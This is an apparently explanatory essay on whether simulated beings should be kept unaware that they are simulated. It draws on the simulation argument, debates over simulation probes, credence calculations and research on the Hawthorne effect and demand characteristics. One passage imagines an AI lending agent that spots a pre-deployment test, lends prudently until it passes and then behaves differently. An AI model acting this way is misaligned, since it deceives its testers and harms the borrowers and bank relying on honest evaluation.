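# Should simulated observers be kept unaware that they are simulated?

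## What would it mean for a simulated observer to know its status?

A simulated observer is an agent inside a computation that someone else runs. The computation produces both the agent's surroundings and its thinking, so a person wearing a virtual-reality headset does not count. Researchers already run small simulations of this kind. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad 2023) mentions work on social simulations of 25 agents built from instances of ChatGPT. Philosophers have also discussed far larger simulations, whose inhabitants would be as conscious as any human. In both cases, whoever runs the simulation has to decide what its inhabitants may find out about it.

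Suppose a researcher wants to know how people respond when their bank fails. She simulates a town with a bank, shops, a newspaper and residents who gossip, then makes the bank fail. In a single run, the panic might start only because a baker happened to overhear a cashier. So she runs the simulation thousands of times, varying the size of the bank's losses or the hour at which the rumour starts, and looks for patterns across the runs. Before she begins, she has to decide whether the townspeople may know they are simulated.

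In this case the researcher is the *simulator*, the townspeople are her *subjects*, and the real depositors she hopes to learn about are the *target*. *Disclosure* is any act by which she tells or shows the subjects that they are simulated, such as printing a notice in the newspaper or letting them read their own program code. A townsperson can also learn this without disclosure, by working it out alone.

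The obvious reason not to tell simulated observers that they are simulated is the *observer effect*: subjects who know or believe that someone is studying them may change their behaviour. In a simulated bank run, a depositor who thinks a researcher is watching may queue politely when a real depositor would shove. But being studied and being simulated are separate facts. A townsperson could believe that economists are watching a real town, or that the town is a simulation that nobody watches. Disclosure will usually convey both facts at once, so it may be hard to tell which one changed the behaviour.

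Whether the townspeople feel anything hardly matters for the bank experiment. A "belief" can simply be an internal state that guides what a subject does, and an unfeeling program that classifies its savings as fake might stay out of the queue just as a conscious one would. Consciousness matters much more to what the researcher owes her subjects.

### From never wondering to seeing proof

"Knowing" covers too much ground to be useful here, so it helps to separate four states in which a subject might be.

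Most townspeople will never have considered whether they are simulated. They have no opinion on it, which is different from having rejected the idea. Strange surroundings need not make them wonder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that dreams are full of absurdities, yet dreamers usually fail to realise that they are dreaming.

Some subjects will suspect that they are simulated. A townsperson may have seen something odd, such as a street that was missing for a moment, or she may have reached the idea by reasoning alone. Bostrom gives little weight to reports of "glitches", because people would make them in an unsimulated world too, and even in a simulated one the most likely causes would be illusion, faulty memory and fraud. Real people can also reason their way to the suspicion. This matters to the researcher because a simulated town with a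 few such sceptics may resemble the real one more closely than a town with none. The relevant condition is *matched evidence*, which holds when the simulated subjects have the same evidence about their own status as the target has about its own.

A subject who has been told that it is simulated is in a third state, which is less definite than it sounds. If a stranger announced the truth in the market square, the townspeople would probably take the stranger for a crank. What they ought to conclude depends on who is speaking and exactly what the speaker discloses. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a villain on the moon, Dr. Evil, who receives a letter from an organisation that never misleads anyone. According to the letter, a duplicate of Dr. Evil is now in a replica of his base, having exactly the same experiences and reading the same letter,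 and the senders will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil learns from the letter that a duplicate exists, but not which of the two he is.

Lastly, the simulator may show a subject proof. In Bostrom's examples, a window pops up in mid-air with text saying that the reader lives in a computer simulation, or the simulators bring the subject into their own world. The window's text alone would be just another way of telling the subject. The window is persuasive because it hangs in the air, which would be hard to arrange in an unsimulated world (though the subject might be hallucinating). There seems to be no equivalent proof that a world is *not* simulated. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene argues that no experiment could establish this, because a simulation could include the very observations that seemed to establish it.

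These four states describe how a subject got its information. They don't describe how strongly it believes, which is usually measured as *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A townsperson who has read a lot of philosophy might hold a credence of 0.3 that she is simulated, while her neighbour, who has just heard the truth from a drunk, stays at 0.001. So when the researcher asks whether her subjects "know", she is asking how high their credence is, what it is based on, and whether it is high enough to change what they do about the bank.

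### Knowing which observer one is

More facts about the world would not solve Dr. Evil's problem. He lacks what philosophers call a *self-locating* belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* introduces the idea with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his own cart only when he came to believe that *he* was making a mess. David Lewis extended the point by imagining two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is.

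A townsperson could have a complete and accurate catalogue of one real town and nine simulated copies, including every inhabitant of each, and still not know which entry was hers. A researcher can therefore tell her that simulated towns exist without telling her that her own town is one of them. Even that limited disclosure can greatly change how likely she thinks it is that she is simulated.

How far it should move depends on an *indifference principle*. Elga's version holds that if two observers exist in the same world and nothing in their experience distinguishes them, each should give equal credence to being either one. Dr. Evil should then assign a probability of one half to being the duplicate, and Elga thinks he should surrender if he cares enough about avoiding torture.

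The argument for the even split uses a coin toss. Al goes to sleep, and researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Whatever the result, they duplicate Al, and the duplicate wakes with the same experiences as the original. On waking, Al should have a credence of 0.1 in heads. If he then learned that he was the original, his credence should stay at 0.1, because the duplication happens either way. Elga claims that it should also stay at 0.1 if Al learned instead that either the coin fell heads and he is the original, or it fell tails and he is the duplicate. If that is right, "tails and original" and "tails and duplicate" are each nine times as likely as "heads and original". The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, at 0.45 each, and the two heads cases are 0.05 each. The argument depends almost entirely on Elga's claim, and anyone who doubts the even split can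 doubt that claim on the same grounds. Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more generally that such principles confuse risk, where one knows the odds, with uncertainty, where one does not.

### The simulation argument

The best-known use of an indifference principle applies it to the whole of humanity. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, starts from the assumption that minds can run on computers, so that a program which reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail would have experiences. He then estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind with less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. A civilisation with such machines could run a vast number of *ancestor simulations*, detailed simulations of its own past or of variants of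 it. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisation at the human level survives long enough to build such machines.
2. Almost no civilisation that has them is interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all observers with experiences like ours are simulated.

Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations that survive, *q* the fraction of survivors that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of human-like observers who are simulated is then *pqN* / (*pqN* + 1). Suppose only one civilisation in a hundred survives, one survivor in ten is interested, and each interested civilisation runs 9,000 simulations. Then *pqN* is 9, and the fraction is 9/10. If *N* is astronomically large, the fraction can stay low only if *p* or *q* is close to zero.

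Bostrom uses what he calls a "bland" indifference principle to get from the fraction of observers who are simulated to a belief about oneself. If a fraction *x* of observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and one has no information about which group one belongs to, one's credence in being simulated should be *x*. If nine simulated observers and one real observer all have the same evidence, each should have a credence of 0.9. He compares this to a gene sequence with no visible effects. Someone who knows that 90% of the population carries the sequence, and who has never been tested, should be 90% confident of carrying it. Betting also supports this credence, because if all ten observers bet that they are simulated, nine of them win.

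None of this implies that we are probably simulated. Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence about evenly among the three propositions, and in 2025 he said only that the probability is "substantial". Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, attributes to him a figure of around 20%. David Chalmers has put it at about 25%, according to Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023). Godfrey-Smith himself does not take the possibility seriously. He doubts that experience like ours could exist in ordinary computers at all, because he thinks it depends on fine timing and large-scale electrical rhythms in living brains, which a program could represent without having. He also sees no good reason why anyone would build such simulations in large numbers.

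The indifference principle has also been criticized. Bostrom's version applies more widely than Elga's, since it covers minds that are merely similar in kind, and Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* argues that it cannot support Bostrom's argument. Suppose a woman had a very particular evening, down to a stubbed toe, and is almost certain that no other human has had one like it. A "suman" is either a human who had such an evening or a simulated being who did not. Since hardly anyone has had that evening, the fraction of observers who are sumans almost equals the fraction who are simulated. If she applies the principle to both groups and gets a credence above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a suman, her credence that she is both must be above 0.75. But a simulated suman did not have the evening, so she would have to be more than 75% confident that she missed an evening she remembers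 perfectly well.

The natural reply is that "suman" is a contrived category and "simulated" is not. Weatherson answers that no purely formal rule separates them, and that we have no positive reason to think our ordinary evidence is neutral on whether we are simulated. He concludes that a person may rationally stay very confident of being human while knowing that most human-like beings are simulated. Bostrom (2005) responded to the challenge from contrived categories and to related worries about what counts as evidence in *The simulation argument*, but the dispute continues.

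The question of disclosure, though, depends little on who is right about the exact number. The arguments below require only that a subject's credence in being simulated be above zero, because evidence cannot raise a credence of zero. The researcher still faces her problem if Godfrey-Smith is right about consciousness, because it arises as long as her townspeople can form a view about where they are and act on it.

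### What the simulation is for

The strength of the case for concealment depends on what the simulator wants. Saad sorts large social simulations partly by purpose. He thinks that, barring catastrophe or strict regulation, there is a more than 90% chance that people will run at least thousands of them within a century for research, entertainment or economic ends.

The bank simulation is *research*. It has a target, and it is useful only if the townspeople respond as real depositors would. Greene therefore argues that subjects who discovered their status would spoil the data of most such projects. Greene also observes that someone who wants to know what caused the First World War needs a great many simulations of it, whereas someone who merely wants to experience the war needs only one. If research generally needs more runs, research simulations could hold most of the simulated observers even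 with equal numbers of both kinds of project.

A simulation for *entertainment* may have no real-world target. Weatherson opens with *The Sims*, a computer game in which players run a neighbourhood of artificial people, and imagines successors whose characters are conscious. If one of those characters discovers that it is simulated, no one draws a false conclusion about a real system. The player might be annoyed at the broken illusion, or might find the discovery the best part of the game. Concealment here serves the player's taste, which seems a weak reason to keep a conscious being unaware of what it is.

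The third purpose is *testing an agent before use*. Suppose a bank wants to put an artificial agent in charge of its lending and first runs it in the simulated town to predict how it will behave with real money and real borrowers. If the agent recognised the town as a test, it could lend prudently until it passed and then lend differently, an opportunity the ordinary townspeople don't have. The tester would therefore conceal the simulation to stop the agent from putting on a performance, whereas the researcher would do so to keep her subjects representative. Saad lists allowing participants to consent as a possible advantage of simulated testing, but an agent can hardly consent to a test it does not know about.

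## Would an experiment be ruined if its subjects learned they were simulated?

Suppose that in one run of the bank simulation, a physicist in the town proves that the town is simulated, and the newspaper prints her proof a week before the bank fails. The researcher must decide whether the run can still teach her anything about real depositors. Greene argues that in most research such a discovery would spoil the results. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024) argue in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes* that it probably wouldn't, and that some simulators might even welcome it.

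### A second difference from real history

Greene's newspaper article *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2019) gives the simplest version of the argument, comparing a simulated world to a drug trial. Patients in a trial must not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. If they find out, the trial is pointless and the researchers have to cancel it. Greene thinks it is reasonable to assume that researchers who simulate a world likewise need its inhabitants not to know that they are simulated.

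His longer paper explains why, starting with the purpose of such simulations. Historians cannot rerun 1914 with one event removed, so they can only guess what would have happened without it. They could test their guesses in a simulation that obeyed the laws of nature and let them change its starting conditions. Greene calls this a *counterfactual historical simulation*. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. He thinks that if we are in a research simulation, it must concern the past, because nobody in our world has yet invented advanced simulation technology.

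Like the bank researcher, they would need many runs. Suppose they want to know whether the First World War would have broken out if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo. They run 1,000 simulations in which the assassin kills him and 1,000 in which the assassin misses, varying small details within each group. War breaks out in 900 runs of the first group and 600 of the second. If the groups differ in nothing else that matters, the assassination raised the chance of war by 30 percentage points.

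Now suppose that in several hundred of the runs where the Archduke survives, physicists also discover that their world is simulated, and the news spreads across Europe. Those runs differ from real history in two ways, so if the generals hesitate, the historians can't tell which difference is the cause. Greene calls the discovery an "additional large divergence" from what actually happened and concludes that it would make the data unreliable.

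Even if the discovery is equally common in both groups, making the comparison fair, the experiment would show what an assassination does to a Europe that knows it is simulated, and the real Europe of 1914 did not believe it was simulated. The historians could throw out the affected runs, which would waste only computing time if the discovery happened at random. But if peace leaves more physicists free to make the discovery, throwing out those runs would remove mostly peaceful histories and make war look more likely than it was.

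Greene's conclusion applies only if the discovery significantly changes the course of events. A proof that three physicists read and then forget would not change it much. Saad also limits the claim, saying that awareness might defeat the purpose of some sorts of simulation. He says only that research runs in general should resemble the real situation in the respects that matter to the question being studied.

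The experiment's results might also be unreliable to begin with. *Can simulations aid counterfactual reasoning?* (Gan, 2025) suggests that simulations may have limited reliability for counterfactual reasoning because they follow a different logic. "If the vehicle had slowed down, snow would have been white" is usually considered true, because snow is white in the actual world. But a simulation of a slowing vehicle contains no snow unless somebody added it. Historians could likewise leave out something that mattered in 1914 without noticing. Their results would then be doubtful before any physicist discovered the simulation, though the discovery could make them even less reliable.

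### Repairing the run

A simulator whose subjects found out might try to fix the run instead of giving up on it. Greene discusses repairs for a different problem, that simulated people might build their own simulations and exhaust the simulators' computing power. The simulators could end such a run or modify it, perhaps by changing the laws of physics so that the simulated computers stop working, or by changing the inhabitants so that they no longer want to build any.

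Greene objects that a modified simulation may no longer bear on the question the simulators were studying, which he calls the *relevance problem*. Historians who want to know how the Europeans of 1914 would have behaved will learn little from simulated Europeans whose minds they have rewritten. Greene thinks that if the subjects discover they are simulated, this destroys the value of a run in the same way a large modification does. If a simulator responds by wiping the memories of everyone on a continent, she therefore adds another divergence to the one she was trying to remove.

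Some repairs seem to avoid this problem, though. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, point out that simulators could rewind the simulation to before the discovery and fix whatever revealed the simulation. In *Don't Fear The Simulators* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), a reply to Greene's newspaper article, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that they could simply make the experimental apparatus report the wrong data. Because the physicists' instrument would have shown nothing unusual in an unsimulated world, a simulator who rewinds to before the measurement and supplies an ordinary reading makes the run more like real history. The relevance problem is serious when a repair changes the people or processes under study, but a false reading on one detector may not change either.

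Greene makes one exception, for simulations built to see what happens when people find out that they are simulated. In those simulations, the discovery is what the researchers set out to study, so it can't count as an unwanted second difference.

### Would the simulators mind?

Greene is mainly concerned with *simulation probes*, physical experiments meant to find out whether the experimenters' own world is simulated. In 2012, physicists at the University of Washington proposed looking for signs of simulation in high-energy cosmic rays. They reasoned that simulators with finite resources would have to divide space and time into discrete steps, which might leave a visible trace. Greene warns that a positive result could lead the simulators to end our world, and argues that this risk outweighs the value of knowing. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham defend probes with a series of replies, most of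 which are meant to hold even if the earlier ones fail.

They begin with the possibility that our simulators are simulated too. If so, the simulators might be especially curious about what happens when a simulated society learns that it is simulated. They think the idea that we are simulated is plausible only if societies are very likely to build simulations. But then simulated societies will probably build them too, and there will be several layers of worlds, each running the one below.

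Layer 1 is the basement world, the one that nobody simulates. If there are only two layers and we are simulated, our simulators must live in the basement. If there are three, we could be in layer 2 or layer 3, so the chance that our simulators live in the basement is one half. With ten layers the chance is one in nine, and with *G* layers it is 1/(*G* − 1).

This calculation assumes that we are equally likely to be in any simulated layer, although some layers may contain far more worlds than others. The astronomer David Kipping counts the worlds. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, supposes that the basement world runs λ simulations, and that a fraction *p* of all simulated worlds go on to run λ simulations each. Layer 2 then contains λ worlds, layer 3 contains *p*λ², and each layer after that contains *p*λ times as many as the one above it. If we are equally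 likely to be in any simulated *world*, the chance that our simulators live in the basement is

1 / (1 + *p*λ + (*p*λ)² + … + (*p*λ)^(*G*−2)).

When *p*λ equals 1, meaning that simulated worlds run one simulation each on average, this comes to 1/(*G* − 1), the same answer as before. But suppose there are three layers and λ is 1,000. If one simulated world in ten runs simulations, *p*λ is 100 and the chance that our simulators live in the basement is about 1%. If one in 10,000 does, *p*λ is 0.1 and the chance is about 91%.

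Counting worlds therefore supports Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's position if simulated worlds usually run many simulations, and weakens it if those worlds rarely run any. Greene expects simulators to face strong pressure to stop their subjects from building simulations, which would keep *p* small. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham think we have very little idea how much computing power the basement has, since its laws of nature may differ from ours, and they expect as many layers of simulation as its computing power allows.

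Even if our simulators are simulated, they may not care about discovery. Historians in layer 5 who want to know why their own great war broke out will compare their runs with a past in which nobody had proved anything about simulation. That past was itself simulated, but this makes no difference to the historians if the people in it didn't know. Simulators who strongly suspect that they are simulated might well want to see how a discovery plays out, and Braddon-Mitchell and Latham suggest that some might even end the runs in which none seems likely. But these simulators would be studying discovery, so they already fall under Greene's exception. The reply gives a reason to think that the exception may be common, but it doesn't help a simulator who is studying something else.

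### Would anyone behave differently?

If the simulators instead care only about what would happen in an unsimulated world, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue, a discovery would barely affect the events that interest them. They rely on a point that Greene himself takes from David Chalmers: if we learned that the world is simulated, trees and hands would still be real, but their underlying nature would be different from what we thought. People would still have to deal with wars, pandemics and a changing climate. Climate scientists and aspiring social workers would have no new reason to take up simulation theory. At most, some physicists might change the subject of their research. The discovery would therefore do little harm to a study of, for example, why Australia once went to war with its emus.

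An anonymous reviewer of Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's paper worried that people who learned that other agents had created their world might lose the sense that they make their own decisions. The two philosophers answer that the simulators need not interfere with anyone's decisions, and that a simulation in which they did would be useless for research. Besides, many religious people already believe that an agent created the world, and it is unclear how much this belief alone affects their behaviour. One of the two also has some early data suggesting that beliefs about outside control have little effect on people's sense of free will, though they do not put much weight on it.

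These are mostly arguments that people would have no good reason to behave differently, but as Braddon-Mitchell and Latham admit, people often change their behavior without one. It takes experiments to find out how differently people behave when they know that a situation is artificial.

Subjects may also have a good reason to change their behavior, because someone could switch off a simulated world. Saad observes that if there is even a small, constant chance of shutdown each year, outcomes further in the future have a lower expected value. A person who took this seriously might go to work as usual tomorrow but rethink her plans for the next thirty years. A researcher studying ordinary life therefore can't assume that if daily routines are unaffected, long-term plans will be too.

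### False discoveries and broken programs

The next reply concerns whether the effects of a discovery, even if large, would be useless to the simulators. To address this, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham distinguish three ways a probe can succeed.

A cosmic-ray detector might record a smooth curve in the basement world but a curve with a break in the simulation, because the program handles the rays a little differently. A probe is *causally successful* when the simulated world gives a different result from the one the basement world would have given. It is *apparently successful* when it has all the visible effects of such a result, such as the odd reading on the meter. It is *fully successful* when it is both, and the experimenters also know what the basement world would have shown and that their own result differs. If the detector recorded the break but the display smoothed it out, the probe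 would be causally but not apparently successful.

A loose cable could produce the same odd reading in the basement. That probe would only appear to succeed, but the scientists could be just as convinced and the newspapers could print the same headlines. The public might then react as it would to a real discovery. So by watching a fully successful probe in a simulation, the simulators could learn what would happen if they came to believe, wrongly, that they were simulated.

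Braddon-Mitchell and Latham illustrate this with two laboratories in the basement, the level of reality that is not simulated. The first believes that its world may be simulated and runs probes to find out. The second is fairly sure that it lives in the basement, but wants to know what would happen if the first announced convincing evidence that their world is simulated. It can find out by running a simulation that contains a copy of the first laboratory and waiting for the announcement. The break in the simulated curve would never have occurred in the basement, but this does not undermine the experiment, because every counterfactual needs some small departure from real history.

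The example shows that somebody could use the data, but the bank researcher can't. She wanted to know what depositors do when their bank fails, but she found out what they do when it fails a week after scientists announce that their world is simulated, which no real depositor had to think about. A single accidental discovery wouldn't tell the second laboratory very much either, since such questions need many runs. Still, the reply gives simulators a reason to keep a run going after a discovery. It also suggests that the depositors' belief in the discovery, true or not, spoils the bank experiment, since an equally convincing false report would do the same damage.

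A discovery might also damage the simulated world itself. The program might crash, the world might turn to gas or ooze, or its laws might change so much that no one could learn anything from later events. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham see no good reason to expect any of this. It would take terrible programming, and a program that bad could fail at any other time too. The programmers may even have taken special care to make sure the program could handle a discovery, given how interesting it would be.

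The two philosophers also consider damage that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. The tiny physical change behind the odd reading could have other effects, which grow until history takes a different course. For that to happen, a great deal of history would have to depend on when individual particles decay, which they find hard to believe. The bank researcher has less to fear, because one more random change should average out across her thousands of runs.

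Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue that the bare possibility of disaster is not enough reason to avoid running a probe. The simulators might also be waiting for a probe, and lose interest if nobody runs one. A rule against anything that might end in disaster would then forbid both running probes and not running them.

### Matching the evidence

Patients in the kind of drug trial that Greene uses as a comparison normally know that they may be taking a placebo, and anyone who understands the procedure may put the chance at one half. The trial still works because both groups have the same uncertainty, so a difference in their health can't be due to a difference in what they believe. If one group learns something that the other doesn't, their beliefs could account for the difference.

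A simulated experiment also has two groups, the subjects and the target, and it needs matched evidence for the same reason.

Alexander's reply is strongest on this point. He argues in his Slate Star Codex post that every civilisation probably asks at some stage whether it is simulated, including the real one that a simulation is supposed to copy, so a copy without this debate would be inaccurate. Civilisations that build simulations have probably thought a good deal about their own status, so they should be no more alarmed when their subjects raise the question than when they develop science or religion.

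Turchin and colleagues agree that it may be impossible to simulate the 21st century without some scientists who think they are in a simulation. They expect philosophical speculation to be harmless, but worry about undeniable glitches. They also note that people have discussed the possibility for about twenty years and the world is still here, which suggests that the simulators, if there are any, tolerate such discussion. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because if the world had ended, nobody would be left to notice.

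Greene accepts part of this. He says that philosophers in the basement would produce the same theories, so theorising is not a divergence. Running a probe doesn't seem to be one either, because real physicists might also run one. Only a positive result would have no counterpart in the basement, except when faulty equipment produced one. Alexander's argument therefore covers debating and testing whether we are simulated, but not a positive result. For that, he needs his other suggestion, that the simulators could fake the readings.

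How many people in a simulation should suspect that they are simulated depends on the period. A simulated village in the year 1400 should contain nobody who has heard of the simulation argument, while a simulated university in 2020 should contain quite a few people who have. Kipping calculates that the probability that we are simulated is below one half, because he gives equal starting probability to the hypothesis that civilisations run such simulations and the hypothesis that nobody does, and on the second hypothesis no one is simulated. If humanity began to run such simulations, the second hypothesis would be false and the probability would jump. If real people reasoned in this way, an accurate simulation of that moment would be full of people who were nearly certain that they were simulated, and keeping them ignorant would make it less accurate.

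### Choosing a crop and saving for old age

The size of the distortion depends on two things: how far the subjects' credence in being simulated differs from the target's, and how strongly the behaviour under study depends on that credence. Let *B*(*c*) be the amount of some behaviour, such as the share of income that people save, when their credence is *c*. The distortion is then

*B*(subjects' credence) − *B*(target's credence).

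This is zero if the two credences are equal, however high, or if *B* is the same at both, however far apart they are. Greene concentrates on cases where subjects receive proof and the target does not, so the credences are far apart. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham say that ordinary life would go on as before, meaning that *B* would hardly change.

Suppose that real and simulated people both start with a credence of 0.1 that they are simulated. Everyone believes that if the world is simulated, there is a 3% chance each year that someone will switch it off. Then only the simulated people receive proof that they are simulated, and their credence rises to 0.99.

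One subject is a farmer choosing between wheat and barley. She expects the wheat to bring in 120 coins at harvest, half a year from now, and the barley 100. Another is a young clerk with 1,000 coins, who can spend them now or put them into a pension that will pay 2,000 in thirty years. Both want as many coins as possible on average, counting only those they can spend before the world ends. A simulated world has a 97% chance of surviving each year, so its chance of lasting thirty years is 0.97^30, or about 40%.

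| Decision | Before the proof (credence 0.1) | After the proof (credence 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat or barley | Wheat: 119.8 against 99.8 | Wheat: 118.2 against 98.5 |
| Spend or save | Save: 1,880 against 1,000 | Spend: 1,000 against 814 |

The proof makes no difference to the farmer's choice. Both harvests come at the same time, so the risk of shutdown lowers their expected value by the same proportion, and wheat remains the better crop at any credence. Simulated wheat also feeds simulated children just as well after the proof as before. A researcher studying how farmers respond to prices could keep this run, as Braddon-Mitchell and Latham would expect.

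The simulated clerk was going to save but spends everything after seeing the proof, while the real clerk, who has seen no proof, goes on saving. A researcher who used this run to predict pension savings would get the wrong answer, as Greene would expect. But nothing was wrong with the run before the proof, even though everyone in it suspected that the world might be simulated, because the real clerk had the same suspicion and made the same choice.

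The effect also doesn't grow steadily with credence. This clerk switches from saving to spending only when her credence passes about 0.83, so a rumour that raised it from 0.1 to 0.5 wouldn't change her choice. People in a whole population would switch at different points, so the same rumour would probably change what some of them did.

The 3% yearly chance of a shutdown is invented, and the clerk's decision depends heavily on it. If people thought the chance was only one in 10,000, a clerk certain of being simulated would still expect about 1,994 coins from the pension, and would save. The researcher therefore needs to know both whether her subjects would believe they were simulated and what they would expect the simulators to do.

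Keeping subjects ignorant can cause the same error in reverse. Suppose the real society has received proof, so that its credence is 0.99 and its clerks have stopped saving. If a researcher removed that proof from her simulation, her simulated clerks would still save for old age. She would have to let them see the proof to get an accurate result.

The newspaper report in the bank simulation could also reveal more than the fact that the town is simulated. If depositors learn only that fact, most who hear a rumour about the bank must still decide whether to withdraw their money today or tomorrow. The simulation is very unlikely to be shut down overnight, so the news may affect their choice little more than it affects the farmer's, provided that knowing about an observer doesn't make them more polite. But if they also learn that the researcher is studying bank failures, sensible depositors will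 start queuing before there is any rumour.

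## How do people behave when they know an experiment is not real life?

The newspaper in the simulated town could report that a researcher is watching, that she is studying bank failures, or that the town's money exists only inside a computer. Each report might change the depositors' behaviour differently. Psychologists would struggle to convince volunteers that they are simulated, but they have run experiments on people who know they are being watched, people who know what the experimenter hopes to find, and people who know that the stakes are not real. The last case is the closest to knowing that one is simulated. The other two still matter, because telling people that they are simulated will often also reveal that they are being watched and what the researcher hopes to find.

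### Being watched

The idea that people work harder when someone studies them comes largely from experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, a telephone factory near Chicago where women assembled relays and wound coils of wire. In 1924 the US National Research Council began testing whether better lighting raised output there. According to later textbooks, output rose every time the experimenters changed the lighting, and kept rising when they returned to the poor light they had started with. The *Hawthorne effect*, a change in behaviour that comes from taking part in a study, is named after the plant.

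Nobody had properly analysed the lighting data, and most scholars thought they no longer existed. For *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, the economists Levitt and List (2009) found the data in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The experimenters had always changed the lighting on a Sunday, when the factory was closed, so the women first worked under it on Monday morning. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting had not changed, because the women always produced very little on Saturdays.

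Levitt and List found only hints of a subtler effect. Output was 3 to 4% higher during experiments than before them, after allowing for the weather, the amount of light and the general trend. This difference disappeared when they compared only days from the same room and month, so output didn't change abruptly when an experiment started or stopped. The women also responded slightly more to the lamps, which they knew the experimenters controlled, than to daylight, but a typical adjustment to the lamps changed output by less than 1%. Izawa and colleagues (2011) object that this reanalysis glosses over critical details of the experiments, but the original data are still a poor basis for believing in a large effect.

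Better evidence comes from studies designed to look for the effect. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 of them, nearly all in health research. Some of the differences were large. When a nurse secretly watched staff in intensive care units, they used antiseptic hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it. After the hospital announced that she would be watching, they used it on 45%. Paediatricians prescribed antibiotics in 46% of viral cases, but in only 17% when researchers were recording the consultation, although antibiotics do no good in either situation. But obstetricians who knew their accuracy was being studied were no better at estimating the weight of unborn babies, and academics who knew they were in a study wrote no better peer reviews.

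These results might differ because a doctor can decide to clean her hands but can't simply decide to be better at guessing weights. If so, the bank researcher should worry, since people can also easily decide whether to join a queue or stay at home.

Across the 14 studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the odds of the behaviour were on average 1.17 times as high among people who knew they were being studied or who had answered questions about their behaviour. If half of an unstudied group did something, about 54% of a studied group would do it. In the five randomised trials alone, the odds were 1.06 times as high, which is compatible with no effect. McCambridge and colleagues warn against relying on these averages because the studies measured such different things, and they conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect.

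The effect may also wear off. In one study, patients at outpatient clinics reported 13% better care when researchers sat in on the consultations, but quality returned to its old level after 10 to 15 consultations. Townspeople who had known for years that somebody was watching might therefore behave normally when their bank failed.

Even when an effect persists, it may not ruin a comparison. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (2022), a newer review, begins with a French trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination, which covered 10,597 patients. Vaccination was no more common where doctors displayed the posters than where they didn't. But vaccination rose by about 3% from the previous year in both groups, while it fell by 2.4% across the district. If taking part in the trial caused the rise, the comparison was still fair, but both vaccination rates were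 unusually high. The bank researcher might also learn whether larger losses cause more panic, yet get the total number of withdrawals wrong.

### Guessing what the experimenter wants

People who know that they are in an experiment usually wonder what it is for. The psychiatrist Martin Orne argued that this was a serious problem for psychology. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), he describes asking some acquaintances for a favour and then telling them to do five push-ups. They asked why, while others who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where to do them.

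Orne's laboratory looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. Each volunteer got a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on every sheet, and no watch. The volunteers were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. In another version, volunteers had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still went on for hours. They said afterwards that they had taken it for a test of endurance or something similar. Orne tried this on only three or four people per group and called the work highly informal, but it suggests that being in an experiment makes people willing to do a great deal they would not otherwise do.

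Orne thought that most volunteers want to be a "good subject", one whose behaviour helps the experiment succeed. They look for clues about what the experimenter expects and tend to do it, often without realising. He called the full set of these clues the experiment's *demand characteristics*. They include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the treatment is supposed to change something.

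He tested the idea on sensory deprivation, which researchers believed could disturb people's thinking and perception. Volunteers signed alarming release forms and then spent four hours in a room with a red panic button. They were not deprived of sensation, since the room was well lit and had comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. Ten control subjects spent the same time in the room without the button, after hearing that they were only controls. The people with the panic button showed more of the expected effects on 13 of 14 measures, although only six differences were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard.

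Orne suspected that demand characteristics don't always push people towards the expected result, which would make them harder to correct for. He suggested that when the purpose is too obvious, people may try so hard to be honest that they end up biased the other way. Later experiments give this some support. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers gave participants information about the hypothesis. On average, this moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, which means about 58% of the informed participants would score above the average uninformed one. But the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between a shift of 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis and 0.46 away from it.

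Some experiments find no effect from telling participants the hypothesis. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), 2,254 people shared out money, judged a moral dilemma or did an exercise meant to change their attitude to a group. Some of them read the hypothesis first. They believed what they read about the study's purpose, but it made no detectable difference to their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, since its range includes zero. People filling in a form at home may also feel less need to please an experimenter than Orne's volunteers did. Evidence from everyday settings is scarce. *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings* covers only seven studies, one of them experimental.

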